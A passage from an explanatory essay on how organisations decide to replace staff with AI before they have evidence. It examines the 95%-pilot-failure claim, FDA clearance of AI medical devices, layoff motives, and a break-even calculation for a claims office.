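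Staff numbers fell by 44%, far more than costs did. The figures may cover different periods, or the agents and other expenses may have used up much of the saving. The figures also don't measure whether customers' problems were solved. Salesforce had used its agents on a large scale before announcing the cuts, so it had some experience to base the decision on, but nobody outside the company can judge how well that experience supported it.

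A test can also end in a decision not to automate. McDonald's tried IBM's automated ordering system at more than 100 American drive-through restaurants and ended the trial in July 2024. Customers had posted videos of absurd orders, but the company did not publish the system's error rates, and it said it still expected to use voice ordering eventually. The trial involved only a small fraction of McDonald's thousands of restaurants, and crews there could take orders again the day after it ended.

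In TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*, a restaurant operator reports that automated ordering removed the need for a drive-through position. An accounting firm says AI raised its capacity by 30% to 40%, so it needed fewer new staff than planned, and a law firm estimates that each lawyer saves two to three hours a week. Such results are easy to miss because jobs that are never advertised don't get reported in the news. They are also managers' own estimates, and TechInformed describes job cuts due to AI as the exception among the firms.

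News coverage gives a distorted picture for the same reason. Reporters are more likely to cover a bank that apologises to 45 workers than a payroll office that cuts its backlog. Some failures also go unreported, because a company can leave a poor system running without checking its errors, or cancel a pilot without announcing it. A principal therefore can't work out how often automation fails from the number of published reversals.

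Collections of successes have the opposite bias. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) draws lessons from 51 successful deployments. If 40 of the 51 had run a pilot first, pilots would seem to help. But if the same share of failed deployments had also run one, deployments with a pilot would have been no more likely to succeed than those without. Studies of successes can suggest methods to try, but finding out which ones make success more likely requires a comparison with failures.

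### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most widely repeated failure rate for corporate AI pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA. News reports turned its main finding into the claim that 95% of pilots fail. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

The 95% comes from a chart about AI tools built for a particular task. It shows that 60% of organisations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one to successful use. For every 100 organisations, the numbers therefore break down like this:

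- 40 never investigated such a tool
- 40 investigated one but did not pilot it
- 15 piloted one without reaching successful use
- 5 reached successful use

Of the 95 organisations without a success, 80 had never run a pilot. In total, 20 organisations had run one, and 5 of them succeeded, a success rate of 25%. For general tools such as ChatGPT, the chart shows that 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had used the tool successfully, so 80% of the pilots succeeded.

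The report also defined success vaguely, counting a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity, profit or both. Executives can see gains that don't exist, and a useful tool may not visibly change profit within a few months. The researchers called their figures directionally accurate and noted that the figures came from interviews rather than company accounts.

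The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it is only two or three of them. Three successes out of 52 give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%, and that assumes a random sample, which this was not. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, and its report recommends systems that remember and learn, so it has an interest in readers accepting its explanation for the failures.

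The report may still be right that many organisations struggle to turn pilots into profits, and McKinsey's unchanged 37% also suggests this. But both figures combine customer service, marketing, programming and much else, so neither gives the claims office a useful estimate of its own chances, and it would learn far more from its own closed claims.

### Where the law requires evidence first

An insurer or bank can usually automate routine office work without showing anyone test results. In the United States, a company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell software for diagnosing disease, and the FDA asks for evidence before granting it. But that evidence often doesn't include a trial in which doctors use the software on new patients.

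Most AI medical devices enter the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Makers can often do this with stored images or records. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Makers had tested 148 prospectively, on patients who enrolled after the study began, and only 22 in randomised trials.

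*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) is a later review of 903 devices. Public documents described a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of these studies, 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised. The documents therefore described prospective studies for less than 5% of all the devices, compared with 28% in the earlier count, probably because the researchers used different documents and definitions. Makers may also have unpublished studies.

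Not every device needs a prospective trial. If software measures the size of an organ in a scan, comparing its results with careful expert measurements on stored scans may be enough. If software is used to choose which patients a doctor sees first, a test on stored scans can't show whether patients do better, because that depends on how doctors respond.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial, but neither had most AI devices overall, so this doesn't prove that the missing trials caused the recalls.

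Even this limited requirement gives hospitals a public summary of what the maker tested, which they can compare with their own patients. Most companies that automate office work never see such a summary. Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals adopted without FDA clearance, didn't have one either, and the University of Michigan had to find out for itself how poorly the model worked there. A principal can write a similar requirement into its contract with the supplier, covering test results by type of case and the right to run its own test before paying.

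### Why organisations decide before they have evidence

Competition gives managers a reason to hurry. Gizmodo's *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years* reports that nearly all chief executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI projects to lead to layoffs. An executive who believes that every rival is about to cut costs may see a year-long trial as a danger to the company. But competition is a poor reason to skip every check, since the claims office can test a model on 300 old claims for about $16,000 and have the results within weeks.

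Investor pressure is harder to assess. In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) describes a study he and his colleagues made of hundreds of announcements by American public companies over five years. When companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more AI-related job cuts. Ma believes managers cut jobs to show a quick return on their spending. But both kinds of announcement could also have increased because AI became a fashionable explanation for investments and job cuts.

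Ma found that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and for more than half of them it was negative or near zero. Shares in the payments company Block did jump when it announced cuts, and a few visible gains like that may be enough to encourage other managers to make cuts too. Ma's research also suggests a drawback that testing the AI system would not reveal. Employees became much more negative about AI after such layoffs, and companies with more negative employees tended to be less productive.

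In other cases, AI is a reason for the cuts even though nobody expects it to do the work. Angelo reports that companies such as Microsoft and Meta have cut staff to free money for AI infrastructure. A test of whether AI could replace those employees would not have affected those decisions. The companies would still need to know who would take over the employees' duties.

AI can also be a pretext for layoffs. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes some supposed AI layoffs as corrections to pandemic hiring. A survey by the careers website Resume.org, covered by the business association NJBIA, found that about six in ten companies emphasise AI when they explain cuts because it sounds better than financial trouble. Where AI is a pretext,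 the lack of a test shows that the stated reason was false, rather than that the company trusted AI too much.

This also weakens counts of "AI layoffs", which rely on the employer's explanation. Angelo cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that employers attributed 49,135 layoffs to AI in the first four months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more automation, employers' greater willingness to name AI as the reason, or both.

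A company may also have measured AI's value for a purpose other than replacing staff. S&P Global found that 64% of enterprises wanted AI to make processes more efficient, while 24% aimed to reduce staff. A pilot in which employees work faster with an assistant can satisfy the first aim. If management later uses the same result to justify replacing those employees, it is relying on a trial that never tested the AI system alone.

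The best argument for deciding early is that AI may soon improve enough to do the work. Block cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, presented this as a bet on where AI was heading, according to Hoque and colleagues, though he also blamed earlier over-hiring. Recent progress gives the argument some support. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so a company that rejected AI because of its 2025 tests and never checked again would have been relying on badly outdated results.

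A company can't replace staff as soon as models improve. It also has to connect the models to its software, reorganise the work and find out which duties the old jobs included. McKinsey's survey respondents had overestimated how quickly job losses would follow.

The claims office can calculate how confident it must be that the model is ready before dismissing its four handlers. They cost about $400,000 a year, so dismissing them now instead of waiting six months for proof saves $200,000 if the model is ready. Suppose a wrong decision would cost $600,000 in temporary staff, recruitment and badly handled claims. Dismissing the handlers now is then worthwhile only if the chance that the model is ready exceeds 600/(200 + 600), or 75%. The office can risk less by leaving a vacancy unfilled when someone resigns and testing each new version of the model while the remaining handlers can still take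 the work back.
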